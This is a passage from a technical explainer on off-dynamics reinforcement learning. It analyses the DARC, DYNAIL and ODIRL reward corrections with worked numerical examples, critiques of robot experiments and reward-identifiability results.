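where the average is over outcomes in the practice world. A KL divergence is never negative, so single transitions can earn a bonus but no action can earn one on average. The best an action can do is zero, when its outcomes have the same probabilities in both worlds. Eysenbach and colleagues also interpret the divergence in terms of data storage. Compressing a log of practice outcomes with a code designed for the deployment world takes extra space, here about 1.15 bits per attempt.

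The average can also reveal sign errors, which are easy to make because papers use different labels and programmers differ on which class a classifier should call positive. With the ratio upside down, the average would be +0.79, and the policy would earn more by exploiting the difference between the worlds. With the right formula applied to samples from the deployment world, the average would be 0.3 × (−1.10) + 0.7 × 1.95, or about +1.03. Anyone training the policy can log the running average on the samples that receive the correction. If it stays clearly above zero, the ratio is upside down, the samples come from the wrong world, or the classifiers are poor.

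### Why it is a penalty and not an estimate

Because the average is a divergence, one can describe DARC without ratios. It maximises reward and entropy in the practice world, but only among policies whose total divergence along the way stays below some limit. Eysenbach and colleagues use this form to prove that, under certain conditions on the two worlds, the resulting policy is close to optimal in deployment. In the blog post *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, Eysenbach (2020) explains more informally that the agent should avoid actions that would reveal which world it is in.

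This is different from estimating how well an action will do in deployment. Take three actions and let a success be worth 1:

| Success in practice | Success in deployment | Average corrected reward in practice | True average reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.79 = 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 − 1.03 = −0.73 | 0.9 |

Without a correction, the agent would choose the action in the top row, the worst of the three in deployment. With it, the agent prefers the action that works equally well in both worlds, but ranks the action that works best in deployment last. This is because the penalty depends on how much the outcomes differ, regardless of whether the difference helps or hurts.

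If a success is worth 10, the corrected rewards are about 8.2, 5.0 and 2.0, and the agent goes back to the action with a true average of 3. The divergences haven't changed, but they are now small compared with the reward.

Multiplying the reward by the ratio, instead of adding the ratio's logarithm, would give an unbiased estimate. For the action in the top row, with a success worth 1, that gives 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, the true value. Eysenbach and colleagues tried weighting samples this way, but it performed poorly, which they attributed to the weights' numerical instability.

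What they prove about the corrected return is that it is a lower bound on a different quantity,

log E_deployment[exp(Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ))].

The exponential gives lucky outcomes far more weight than an ordinary average. With a success worth 10, the action in the top row has a value of about 8.8 on this scale, and its corrected reward of 8.2 is below that. But its ordinary average reward in deployment is only 3, so a high corrected return does not guarantee a high expected return. Levine warns that objectives of this kind can favour very risky actions that have some chance of a large reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that maximising the lower bound may avoid some of that risk-seeking, but leave the question open.

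The objective also scores behaviour only in the practice world. Guo and colleagues point out that the same policy may behave differently once deployed.

### The archery test

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the corrected reward with an archery task. An archer chooses an angle and shoots at a target 70 metres away, and the reward is minus the distance by which the arrow misses. The practice range is outdoors, where wind pushes the arrow about a metre to the right on average, with a standard deviation of one metre. The deployment range is indoors, where the average push is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. The best aim is about 0.8 degrees to the left outdoors and straight ahead indoors.

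They trained the classifiers on 10,000 shots from each range, at random angles within two degrees of straight ahead. Then they scored each angle by its corrected reward over 10,000 outdoor shots. The angle with the highest corrected reward did badly outdoors but well indoors, as intended.

However, the scores in this test are the logarithm of the average exponential of the corrected reward, whereas DARC maximises the plain average. The correction is exact for these scores because the ratio turns an outdoor average into an indoor one. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the plain average gave no meaningful result, perhaps because it is a loose lower bound.

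Their formula for the arrow's flight suggests a more specific explanation. The wind has the same distribution at every angle, so the divergence between the two ranges is also constant, at about 9.4. Subtracting 9.4 from every option doesn't change which one is best, so the average corrected reward still peaks at 0.8 degrees to the left. The archery test therefore shows that the classifiers can recover the ratio, but an archer trained with DARC's own objective would still correct for the wind indoors, because that objective can only steer a policy away from a difference in dynamics that some actions avoid.

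### Broken robots and a wall

The main experiments use the same four robot tasks as the classifier tests. In each, the agent can at least partly avoid the difference between the worlds. Three of the tasks, which use the arm, the two-legged "half-cheetah" runner and the ant, disable one joint in deployment. An agent can reduce the penalty by learning not to rely on that joint. Eysenbach and colleagues chose the joint whose loss caused the largest performance gap between a policy trained without a correction and one trained in deployment, so the tasks leave a lot of room for any correction to help.

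In the fourth task, the half-cheetah earns reward for running in either direction. Running backwards is easier to learn, but the deployment world has a wall about three metres behind the starting point. The task slightly violates the assumption that anything possible in the deployment world is also possible in the practice world, since the robot can bounce off the wall only in deployment.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared DARC with eight baselines, plotting the reward in deployment against the number of deployment steps:

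| Baseline | How it learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | SAC in the practice world, no correction | Far below the best deployment policy on all four tasks |
| Deployment only | SAC in the deployment world | DARC matched or beat its final score on three of four tasks, with 5 to 10 times fewer deployment steps |
| Deployment only, more updates | The same, with ten updates per step | Worked quite well on the arm |
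| Fine-tuning | Practice first, then deployment | Level with DARC on the arm and the half-cheetah with a broken joint |
| Importance weighting | Weights practice samples by the ratio | Well below DARC |
| MBPO | Learns a model of the dynamics | Good on the arm and the half-cheetah with a broken joint, poor on the ant |
| PETS | Learns a model of the dynamics | Good on the arm and the half-cheetah with a broken joint, poor on the ant |
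| MATL | Changes the reward using a classifier that doesn't see actions | Below DARC on all four tasks |

The saving of 5 to 10 times is in deployment steps only. DARC also took ten practice steps for each deployment step, or thirty in the task with the wall, so it did not need less experience overall. It replaced deployment experience with practice experience, which is easier to collect. On the wall task, raising the number of practice steps per deployment step from 10 to 30 or 100 helped a lot.

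DARC's advantage looks smaller on the easier tasks when it is compared with the simpler baselines. On the arm, an agent that trained only in deployment did well once it made ten updates per step, so some of DARC's efficiency there may come from more computation per deployment sample. Fine-tuning, which needs no classifiers, did as well as DARC on two of the four tasks. The evidence for DARC is stronger on the ant and the wall task, where, according to Eysenbach, all the baselines performed poorly. Each curve averages only three random seeds.

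Later tests have been less favourable. Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023) found in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* that DARC was effective with broken robots but prone to fail with other kinds of mismatch. In *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) gave DARC and deployment-only SAC the same 50,000 deployment steps, and DARC had the lower average return on all three tasks. With a change of gravity, DARC scored 1,269 and SAC scored 3,770.

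### A humanoid that learns not to fall

In the last experiment, the correction is the only reward. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a task reward of zero. In the practice world, every episode lasted exactly 300 steps, even if the robot fell over. In the deployment world, the episode ended as soon as it fell. (Eysenbach's blog post describes the two worlds the other way round, but the paper's appendix confirms this version.)

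The rule for ending an episode is part of the dynamics. In the practice environment, an episode normally continues after a fall, but in deployment it cannot, so the classifiers assign a large penalty to continuing after a fall. The DARC agent learned to stay on its feet for nearly the whole episode, while agents trained on the zero reward in either environment fell almost immediately.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour may emerge from the correction without anyone designing a reward for it. But in this test, the safe behaviour came from a visible difference between the two worlds. If falling had the same consequences in both, the correction would be zero and the robot would have no incentive to stay upright.

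## How does the correction let a learner imitate demonstrations from a different world?

DARC corrects an existing reward, but in imitation the learner isn't given one. It has only the expert's recordings from the demonstrator's world and its own attempts in the learner's world. Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning (DYNAIL; Liu et al., 2023) gets a reward from a discriminator, as adversarial imitation does, and adds the log-ratio to it.

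### The objective and the algorithm

DYNAIL models the expert with the maximum-entropy formula, plus a temperature η. The lower η is, the more reliably the expert follows high-reward trajectories:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · Πₜ P_D(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · exp(r(sₜ,aₜ)/η).

The learner's own trajectories have a distribution q(τ) with P_L as the dynamics. As in DARC, minimising KL(q‖p) is the same as maximising

E_q Σₜ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − η log π(aₜ|sₜ) + η(log P_D(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) − log P_L(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)) ].

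This is DARC's objective with a temperature, where the learner practises in its own world and aims for transitions that resemble those of the demonstrator's world. Here r is unknown, so Liu and colleagues replace the first two terms with AIRL's reward, log D − log(1−D). This is standard practice when the expert and the learner share a world, but it is an approximation when their worlds differ, because the discriminator compares how often they encounter each state-action pair, and those frequencies depend on the dynamics as well as on the policy. The discriminator therefore lowers the reward of a learner whose world sends it to states the expert rarely visits, even where the log-ratio is zero.

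The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the learner's world and record the transitions.
2. Train the discriminator D(s,a) to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's.
3. Train a transition classifier and a state-action classifier on the same two sets of data, with the demonstrations as the positive class.
4. Give each of the learner's transitions the reward log D − log(1−D) + η × (transition logit − state-action logit).
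5. Improve the policy on these rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and start again.

With the demonstrations as the positive class, the bracket in step 4 estimates log P_D − log P_L, which has the correct sign for samples from the learner's world. In the derivation, η multiplies both the correction and the entropy term, but the algorithm applies it only to the correction and gives the entropy bonus a separate fixed coefficient, so the user can tune η as a weight.

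The classifiers' task is harder here than in DARC, which runs the same policy in both worlds. DYNAIL's two datasets come from different policies, the expert's and the learner's. Early in training, a classifier can often tell the datasets apart from the state and action alone, and the subtraction has to remove the whole effect of that difference.

### The longer wall again

In the longer-wall maze, a learner stuck against the wall scored better under AIRL's objective than one that took the detour, with a divergence of 0.94 compared with about 1.4.

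The correction reverses this ranking if η is large enough. When the learner pushes down at column four, it stays where it is. This outcome has probability 1 under P_L and 0 under P_D, so the log-ratio is minus infinity, which DYNAIL clips to −5. The stuck learner does this in six of its nine steps, so its average correction is about −3.3η. Every step of the detour has the same effect in both worlds, so its true correction is zero. The detour therefore scores −1.4 and the stuck learner scores −0.94 − 3.3η, so the detour ranks higher when η exceeds about 0.14.

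The classifiers can learn the penalty at column four because both datasets contain that action, with different outcomes. The expert never went to column five, so the data do not show how P_D behaves there, and the networks can only extrapolate the correction. A DYNAIL learner has to act there anyway, whereas the learner that Goel and colleagues propose compares its policy with a small set of others that also fit the demonstrations, and stops at the first state where one of them differs from its own.

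### What happens at η = 1

Two of the three networks DYNAIL trains, the discriminator and the state-action classifier, take (s,a) and learn to separate the demonstrations from the learner's recordings. They also have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Because the two networks have the same task, Liu and colleagues' definitions lead to a simpler form of the reward, though the paper does not mention it.

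At their optimum, both therefore have the same logit, log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Putting it in both places gives

reward = state-action logit + η × (transition logit − state-action logit)

= (1−η) × state-action logit + η × transition logit.

At η = 1 the state-action logit drops out, leaving the logit of a single classifier that separates the expert's transitions (s,a,s') from the learner's. This is ordinary adversarial imitation with the next state added to the discriminator's input. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) gives this reward in its background description of GAIL. In the ideal case, then, a learner can have the η = 1 correction without estimating a transition ratio. AIRL failed in the maze because its discriminator, as described for that experiment, took the state and action as input but not the next state.

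Other values of η change the balance between two divergences. With ideal networks, DYNAIL's average reward is

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) − η × (average of KL(P_L‖P_D) over the pairs the learner meets).

The divergence between state-action distributions always has a weight of one, and η sets the price of being in places where the worlds respond differently. Suppose the expert spends 3% of its time on some pair and the learner 1%, and the action succeeds with probability 0.9 in the demonstrator's world and 0.3 in the learner's:

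| η | Reward for a success | Reward for a failure | Average in the learner's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.20 | −0.85 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3.30 | −2.79 | −0.97 |

At η = 0, the learner earns a bonus for the action because the expert uses it more. At η = 1, the failures almost cancel that bonus. At η = 2, the average reward is clearly negative, and training pushes the learner away from an action that the expert uses three times as often as the learner does. If η is very large, the demonstrations contribute little beyond a record of P_D. In the maze, a learner could then score almost perfectly by walking back and forth near the start, where the two worlds are the same.

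The single-discriminator form is exact only for ideal networks without clipping. In practice, Liu and colleagues clip the discriminator's logit to between −20 and 20 and the correction to between −5 and 5, where 5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 150. In a deterministic simulator, the same action from the same state can lead to slightly different next states in the two worlds, and an ideal transition discriminator would then classify every such transition with certainty. Its rewards would be extreme and would barely distinguish the learner's better attempts from its worse ones. DYNAIL's extra networks are worth keeping in practice because they let it limit the part of the reward that comes from the dynamics without changing the rest, which a single discriminator cannot do.

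The simplification also depends on using AIRL's reward. GAIL's original reward is −log(1−D), and with that the state-action terms would not cancel.

Liu and colleagues also give a more structured formula for the discriminator, which contains the policy and the correction. But their error bound, like the calculation above, assumes an unrestricted discriminator at its optimum. Experiments also support the unrestricted version. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices and found that building the policy's log-probability into the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance.

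### A bias towards the demonstrator's world

DYNAIL's correction is highest when the learner's outcomes would have been likely in the demonstrator's world. Like DARC's correction, it doesn't depend on whether those outcomes are good, so it can discourage the learner from taking a better route that exists only in the learner's world.

If the maze has the demonstrator's shorter wall in both worlds, but the learner's wall has a door directly below the start, the learner can reach the goal in one step. The same move in the demonstrator's world hits the wall, so the step through the door has a log-ratio of minus infinity, clipped to −5. The expert's seven-step route has a correction of zero and matches the demonstrations perfectly, so DYNAIL teaches the learner to take that route instead of going through the door.

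Ordinary adversarial imitation would also miss the door, because the expert never pushed down at the start. To see what the correction adds, suppose the expert chooses a long corridor and a stiff door equally often. The corridor is the same in both worlds, but the door opens on 30% of attempts in the expert's world and 90% in the learner's. These probabilities match those in the DARC example, so the average correction for trying the door is again about −0.79.

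If we treat this as a single decision, the learner does best to try the door in proportion to 0.5 × exp(−0.79η) and the corridor in proportion to 0.5. Although the door has become three times as reliable, the learner tries it less often as η increases, falling from 50% of the time at η = 0 to 31% at η = 1 and 4% at η = 4.

*MOBODY* raises a similar objection to methods that learn from recorded data with a known reward. Those that penalise or discard transitions with a large change of dynamics learn mostly from regions where the two worlds have similar dynamics, and they often fail when the best trajectories lie elsewhere. A learner with a known reward could at least discover that the door saves time, but an imitator has no direct way to distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one, so some caution about outcomes that the expert never faced is reasonable. Whether that caution is worthwhile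 depends on how often the learner's world offers something better.

The correction also does not directly address the opposite case, a transition that only the demonstrator can make, because it applies to the learner's own transitions and the learner never produces that one. The expert's step down through the gap at column four is still a positive example for the discriminator, which keeps rewarding the learner for attempting it. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) addresses this case for demonstrations that show states but not actions. It uses the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions the robot can reproduce, and reduces the influence of the others.

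### Crippled ants and five other tasks

Liu and colleagues tested DYNAIL on simulated robots. For each kind of robot they trained an expert by reinforcement learning in the demonstrator's world and recorded 40 trajectories. The learner then trained in a changed world, without a reward and without access to the original one:

| Robot | What is different in the learner's world |
|---|---|
| Ant | One leg is crippled |
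| Ant | Two legs are crippled |
| Half-cheetah | One joint ignores commands |
| Half-cheetah | There is a wall behind the robot |
| Seven-joint arm | One joint ignores commands |
| Four-legged walker | Friction is fixed at 0.1, where the demonstrator's varied from 0.1 to 4.5 |
| Humanoid | An abdominal joint ignores commands |

The paper compares DYNAIL with six baselines. Behavioural cloning and AIRL do not account for the change of dynamics. State-only AIRL learns a reward that ignores actions, and empowered AIRL (EAIRL) is a variant designed to learn rewards that transfer. GAIFO is a form of GAIL that compares state transitions without actions. Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning (GWIL) uses optimal transport to compare whole trajectories from different worlds.

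All the methods converged well on an ant with no crippled legs, where the two worlds were the same. As the number of crippled legs rose from zero to two, the baselines got worse and DYNAIL's lead grew. DYNAIL also did best on the five other tasks. The ant curves average 20 trials, compared with three random seeds for DARC's results. However, the main results are learning curves of normalised return, with no table of final scores, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of DYNAIL's lead.

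The comparison omits the most important baseline for understanding DYNAIL, an unrestricted discriminator on (s,a,s'). AIRL's discriminator can use the next state only in a restricted form, through its shaping term, and GAIFO's does not take the action as input. The experiments therefore show that accounting for the outcome helps, but not that two extra classifiers work better than one discriminator with a larger input. AIRL and EAIRL may also have been at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues note that both can cope with a change of dynamics if they first learn their reward in the demonstrator's world, but the learners in this comparison apparently could not do so.

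The demonstrations were favourable too. DYNAIL's classifiers had 40 trajectories, much more data on P_D than many imitation studies provide. Orsini and colleagues, for example, gave their learners 11 trajectories per task and, following earlier work, kept only every twentieth state-action pair. DYNAIL's demonstrations also all came from trained agents, and Orsini and colleagues found that such demonstrations are a poor guide to how a method will do with human ones. AIRL's reward, on which DYNAIL is built, did best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −log(1−D) did better with human data.

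Early termination is a separate difficulty for the humanoid, whose episodes can end if the robot gets into an unhealthy position, although the main text describes all the tasks as having a fixed length. Orsini and colleagues found that rewards which are always negative encourage short episodes, and that adversarial imitation needs an explicit "absorbing state" after the end of an episode to remove this kind of bias. DYNAIL's true correction is negative on average wherever the worlds differ, so it can encourage the robot to fall early. DYNAIL still did better than the baselines on the humanoid, but anyone using it on tasks with variable episode lengths should check for this bias.

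Most of these tasks change the robot's body, but newer work includes other kinds of mismatch. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) tested its method, AdaptDICE, on a one-legged hopper under doubled gravity and on an ant with a tenth of normal ground friction. AdaptDICE consistently beat its baselines on both.

### Choosing η without a reward

Liu and colleagues choose the weight η without the usual comparison of returns, because an imitator has no reward with which to compute them. They train a policy for each candidate value of η, then train a fresh classifier to separate that policy's transitions from the expert's. The negative of the classifier's logit, averaged over the policy's transitions, estimates KL(μ_π‖μ_E), where μ is the distribution of whole transitions (s,a,s'). They choose the η with the smallest estimate.

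They tested this on the ant with one crippled leg, using values of η from 0.5 to 1,024. When η is 1,024, the clipped correction can reach a magnitude of 5,120, while the discriminator's logit is limited to 20, so the discriminator has almost no effect. Policies with a lower estimated divergence also had higher returns. That is encouraging for a criterion that needs no reward, but the result comes from a single task, and the method requires a full training run in the learner's world for each value of η.

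The criterion, KL(μ_π‖μ_E), is what DYNAIL minimises at η = 1 when its networks are ideal and nothing is clipped. Under those conditions no other value of η could score better, so if another value does, the reason must be clipping, imperfect classifiers or incomplete training. The paper's list of final settings doesn't include η, so it is unclear how far the tested versions were from a single transition discriminator. Because the criterion measures resemblance to the demonstrator's world, it shares the bias described above and would give a better score to a policy that ignores the shortcut.

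### Beating the reference policy

On the half-cheetah task with a wall, DYNAIL scored higher than the reference policy, an agent that Liu and colleagues trained on the true reward in the learner's world and treated as optimal. This was possible because the reference policy was not optimal. The task, which comes from Eysenbach and colleagues, rewards running in either direction. The reference agent tended to run backwards, which is easier, until the wall stopped it, and it earned little reward after that.

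The demonstrations came from the standard half-cheetah, where the expert ran forwards, so they showed the learner which direction to take. The reference agent did not have this information. DYNAIL's advantage over the reference therefore comes from the demonstrations and is little evidence of the correction's effect.

Its advantage over the other imitators is harder to explain, because they had the same demonstrations. A robot that runs forwards never touches the wall, so along its path the two worlds are identical and the true correction is zero. The correction could still help early in training, when the learner sometimes drifts backwards and hits the wall. Bouncing off the wall is impossible in the demonstrator's world, so the correction would heavily penalise those transitions and give the learner an extra incentive to turn round.

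## Can the correction produce a reward function that carries over to the learner's world?

DYNAIL corrects the learner's own steps during training and produces a policy. Kang and colleagues try to build the correction into the learned reward instead, with their method, off-dynamics inverse reinforcement learning (ODIRL). A reward can be more useful than a policy when the dynamics change. If it captures what the expert wanted, a learner that meets the longer wall can find the detour by optimising the reward.

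### An imagined expert in the learner's world

ODIRL's derivation introduces a surrogate expert, an imaginary demonstrator who acts in the learner's world. Substituting r = f + log P_L − log P_D into the maximum-entropy formula for the real expert turns it into

p(s₀) · Πₜ P_L(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · exp(f).

In theory, a surrogate with reward f produces every trajectory as often as the real expert does. The learner could then imitate the surrogate by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning within a single world.

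Such a surrogate may not exist. In the longer-wall maze, the demonstrated route has probability zero under P_L, so no finite f can make it likely. Random outcomes cause another problem. If r is zero, then for the action that succeeds with probability 0.9 in the demonstrator's world and 0.3 in the learner's, f is 1.10 for a success and −1.95 for a failure. This triples the weight of successes and divides the weight of failures by seven, so the surrogate succeeds nine times in ten. No policy can achieve that rate in the learner's world, because a policy determines actions, not their outcomes. The surrogate also repeats the real expert's paths, whereas an expert working in the learner's world would look for the best path there.

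The algorithm itself is a modified AIRL. It trains a network f(s,a) inside a discriminator that treats the two kinds of sample differently:

- for a demonstration, D = exp(f + αΔ) / (exp(f + αΔ) + π(a|s)), where Δ = log P_L(s'|s,a) − log P_D(s'|s,a)
- for one of the learner's own samples, D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

The scale α sets the strength of the correction. Two classifiers estimate Δ, using data from the learner's occasional visits to the demonstrator's world.

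Kang and colleagues compared ODIRL with several baselines on the point-mass maze and on the half-cheetah and ant with disabled joints. They used three random seeds per task and varied α. They report that the method is effective and scales to high-dimensional tasks. Three seeds are few for adversarial training, where results often differ a lot between runs. ODIRL's visits to the demonstrator's world also gave it more data about that world than AIRL trained only on the recordings, so an advantage over AIRL is hard to attribute to the reward correction alone.

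### Which demonstrations does the reward favour?

Kang and colleagues say that ODIRL gives higher rewards to demonstrations that do not exploit differences between the two worlds. The abstract of a later journal version, *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeats this description. However, the gradient of the discriminator's loss indicates that these demonstrations get lower rewards.

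The discriminator minimises −log D on demonstrations and −log(1−D) on the learner's samples. The derivatives of these losses with respect to f are −(1−D) and D, so each demonstration pushes f up in proportion to 1−D and each of the learner's samples pushes it down in proportion to D. If the demonstrated outcome is unlikely in the learner's world, Δ is negative, which makes D smaller and the upward push larger.

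Suppose exp(f) equals π(a|s) for the 0.9/0.3 action. Without a correction, D is 0.5 and every demonstration pushes f up by 0.5. With α = 1, a demonstrated success has D = 0.25 and pushes f up by 0.75, while a demonstrated failure has D = 0.875 and pushes f up by 0.125. Nine in ten demonstrations are successes, so the average push is about 0.69. An action with the same effect in both worlds still gets a push of 0.5. Training therefore raises the reward most for an action that works much worse for the learner than for the expert.

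If the expert and the learner take the unreliable action equally often, f settles about 0.43 above log π, whereas it settles at log π for an action that is the same in both worlds. This bonus then changes the learner's policy. Suppose an expert faces a single decision and chooses each of these two actions half the time. A learner that chooses actions in proportion to exp(f) ends up choosing the unreliable one 59% of the time. With DYNAIL's correction at η = 1, it chooses that action 26% of the time.

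The two methods differ because they average the same log-ratio over different outcomes. For this action, log P_D − log P_L averages +0.79 over outcomes in the demonstrator's world and −1.03 over outcomes in the learner's. DYNAIL adds the log-ratio to the learner's own steps, so on average it penalizes the action. ODIRL applies it to demonstrations, whose outcomes come from P_D. Since f(s,a) gives successes and failures the same value, it picks up only an average of the log-ratio, which here is a bonus. The bonus is smaller than 0.79 because the learner's samples lower f.

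If f also took the next state as input, it could give successes and failures different values. The table shows the value f − log π would converge to for this action, averaged over outcomes in the learner's world. It assumes that the expert and the learner take the action equally often and that all the networks are ideal.

| Input to f | Without the correction (α = 0) | With the correction (α = 1) |
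|---|---|---|
| (s,a) | 0 | +0.43 |
| (s,a,s') | −1.03 | −1.06 |

When the reward function takes the next state as input, it discourages the action as intended, but it does so almost as well without the correction. This matches the result for DYNAIL, where a single discriminator on whole transitions supplied the η = 1 correction by itself.

The problem is worse in the maze. If the classifiers estimate Δ as −5 for the blocked step down at column four, and the learner attempts that step as often as the expert took it, f converges to a value 2.5 higher than it would without the correction. This gives the learner an additional incentive to push against the wall.

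Kang and colleagues' description fits the sum f + αΔ inside the discriminator, rather than f itself. For a given f, that sum is higher when a demonstration's outcome is also likely in the learner's world. But their algorithm trains the policy on f, which rises to offset a low Δ.

The published equations also give the policy's reward as log(1−D) − log D, with the same reversed sign as the background section of the AIRL paper, while the algorithm trains on f. This reversal can't explain the good results, because it would reverse the imitation as well as the correction. Reversing only the sign of Δ inside the discriminator would turn the bonus of 0.43 into a penalty of the same size. The experiments may have used that sign for Δ, passed the next state to f, or succeeded for some other reason. The journal version links to public code, which is worth checking before relying on the equations to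 use the method.

### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even with the right sign, the correction would have to start from a reward r that explains the expert in the demonstrator's world, and many different rewards do so equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which ones. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, with a known weight λ on the entropy, and that the observer knows the expert's policy perfectly. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

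r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P_D(s'|s,a) v(s')

then produces the expert's policy π_E as its optimal policy. No other rewards do. In a world with 20 states, 20 numbers therefore remain free however many demonstrations the expert provides.

The last two terms come from reward shaping. If a reward can depend on the next state, adding γh(s') − h(s) to it is harmless in every world. Along a trajectory, each h(s') cancels against the −h(s) of the following step, so only a term for the starting state remains, and the policy cannot change that. But a reward that depends only on (s,a) has to absorb the average of h(s') over the next states in the data, which come from the demonstrator's world. It contains γE_{P_D}[h(s')], but for the terms to cancel in the learner's world it would need γE_{P_L}[h(s')]. The error for each action is

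γ(E_{P_D}[h(s')] − E_{P_L}[h(s')]).

Let γ be 0.9, and let h be 10 after a success and 0 after a failure. For the 0.9/0.3 action, the error is 0.9 × (9 − 3) = 5.4. Its effect is clearest when h is the true value of each state, meaning the total reward still to come, and a success is worth 10 in both worlds. The comparison below ignores entropy and leaves out −h(s), which is the same for both actions:

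| Action | Success in demonstrator's world | Success in learner's world | Learned reward | True value in learner's world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A learner that optimises the learned reward chooses the first action, although the second is better in its own world. This error is likely in practice. Fu and colleagues show that when AIRL has an unrestricted f(s,a), training converges to the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state. The advantage already includes the expected value of the next state under P_D, so optimising it under different dynamics mostly encourages the learner to repeat the expert's actions.

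The log-ratio does not remove this error, because it depends only on P_D and P_L, while the error also depends on h. On the learner's own samples, the correction averages −1.03, which lowers the first action from 8.1 to about 7.1 and still leaves it ahead of the second. A weight η above about 3.5 would put the second action ahead, but only by coincidence. If h were 10 after a failure and 0 after a success, the learned reward would be too low by 5.4, and the correction would lower it further.

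Removing the error requires the average of h in the learner's world. The demonstrator's data can give this average if each outcome is multiplied by P_L/P_D, instead of adding the ratio's logarithm. In the example, this gives the correct value, 0.9 × 1/3 × 10 = 3. But this calculation needs a separate estimate of h, and f(s,a) combines h with the reward.

Letting the reward depend on the next state avoids that averaging but allows a different ambiguity, because reward can be moved between an action's possible outcomes as long as its average stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this S'-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Consider the action that succeeds with probability 0.9 in the demonstrator's world and 0.3 in the learner's. If the true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the action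 earns 0.9 on average in the demonstrator's world. A reward of 0 for a success and 9 for a failure has the same average there, so the expert's behaviour cannot rule it out. In the learner's world, the true reward averages 0.3 and the false one averages 6.3. For outcomes that are impossible in the demonstrator's world, the reward can take any value.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a general lemma showing that if the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ in this way, and the dynamics change in enough states, the data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained in the new world. A particular algorithm may still produce a sensible reward, but that choice then comes from the algorithm's design rather than from the demonstrations.

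Another way to choose among the rewards is to fix one by assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the user to specify the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for example that a "do nothing" action always earns zero. This selects a single reward, but if doing nothing actually earns less in some states than in others, that reward contains the wrong shaping and may mislead the learner after a change of dynamics. Learning the reward first and optimising it afterwards also carries estimation errors from the first step into the second. Solving both problems together removes the largest part of one such error, at least when the estimates are already close to the truth, but the user must still choose the right assumption. Results from a simulator of sepsis treatment were consistent with this error analysis.

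### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by restricting the reward. Their discriminator uses

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is the reward to reuse and h absorbs the shaping. After training, they discard h and optimise g in the new world. They prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, an ideal AIRL discriminator recovers g as the true reward plus a constant.

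The proof also requires that chains of links connect every state to every other. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in a single step. The small grid from the longer-wall maze meets this condition because every cell lies on an outer edge, so an agent can either bump into the edge and stay put or move to a neighbouring cell.

In the shifting-maze test, the wall blocked one side during training and the other side afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked. On the ant with two disabled legs, where the transferred GAIL policy had failed, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3, about 40% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward. The scores are means over five runs. The ant learned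 to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state is a disadvantage when the true reward also depends on the action, for example because movement uses energy. On a half-cheetah with unchanged dynamics, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. Fu and colleagues also prove that a learned reward must depend only on the state if it leads to the right policy under all possible dynamics.

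State-only rewards and the log-ratio address different problems. A state-only g contains no average over the demonstrator's outcomes, so the learner can optimise it without correcting for its own dynamics. In the longer-wall maze, a g that is high at the goal and low elsewhere makes the detour the best route. But learning such a reward with AIRL usually involves practising in the demonstrator's world, which DYNAIL's learner cannot do and ODIRL's learner may do only occasionally.

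### Demonstrations from more than one world

If the reward has to depend on actions, demonstrations from a second world can help. The free function v enters the reward through P_D, so a wrong reward that explains the expert in one world usually fails to explain the same expert in another. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different worlds, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if one shaping function in the first world and another in the second produce the same altered reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for worlds with finitely many states. The shaping terms that each world allows form the columns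 of a matrix, and the two matrices placed side by side must have a combined rank of one less than twice the number of states.

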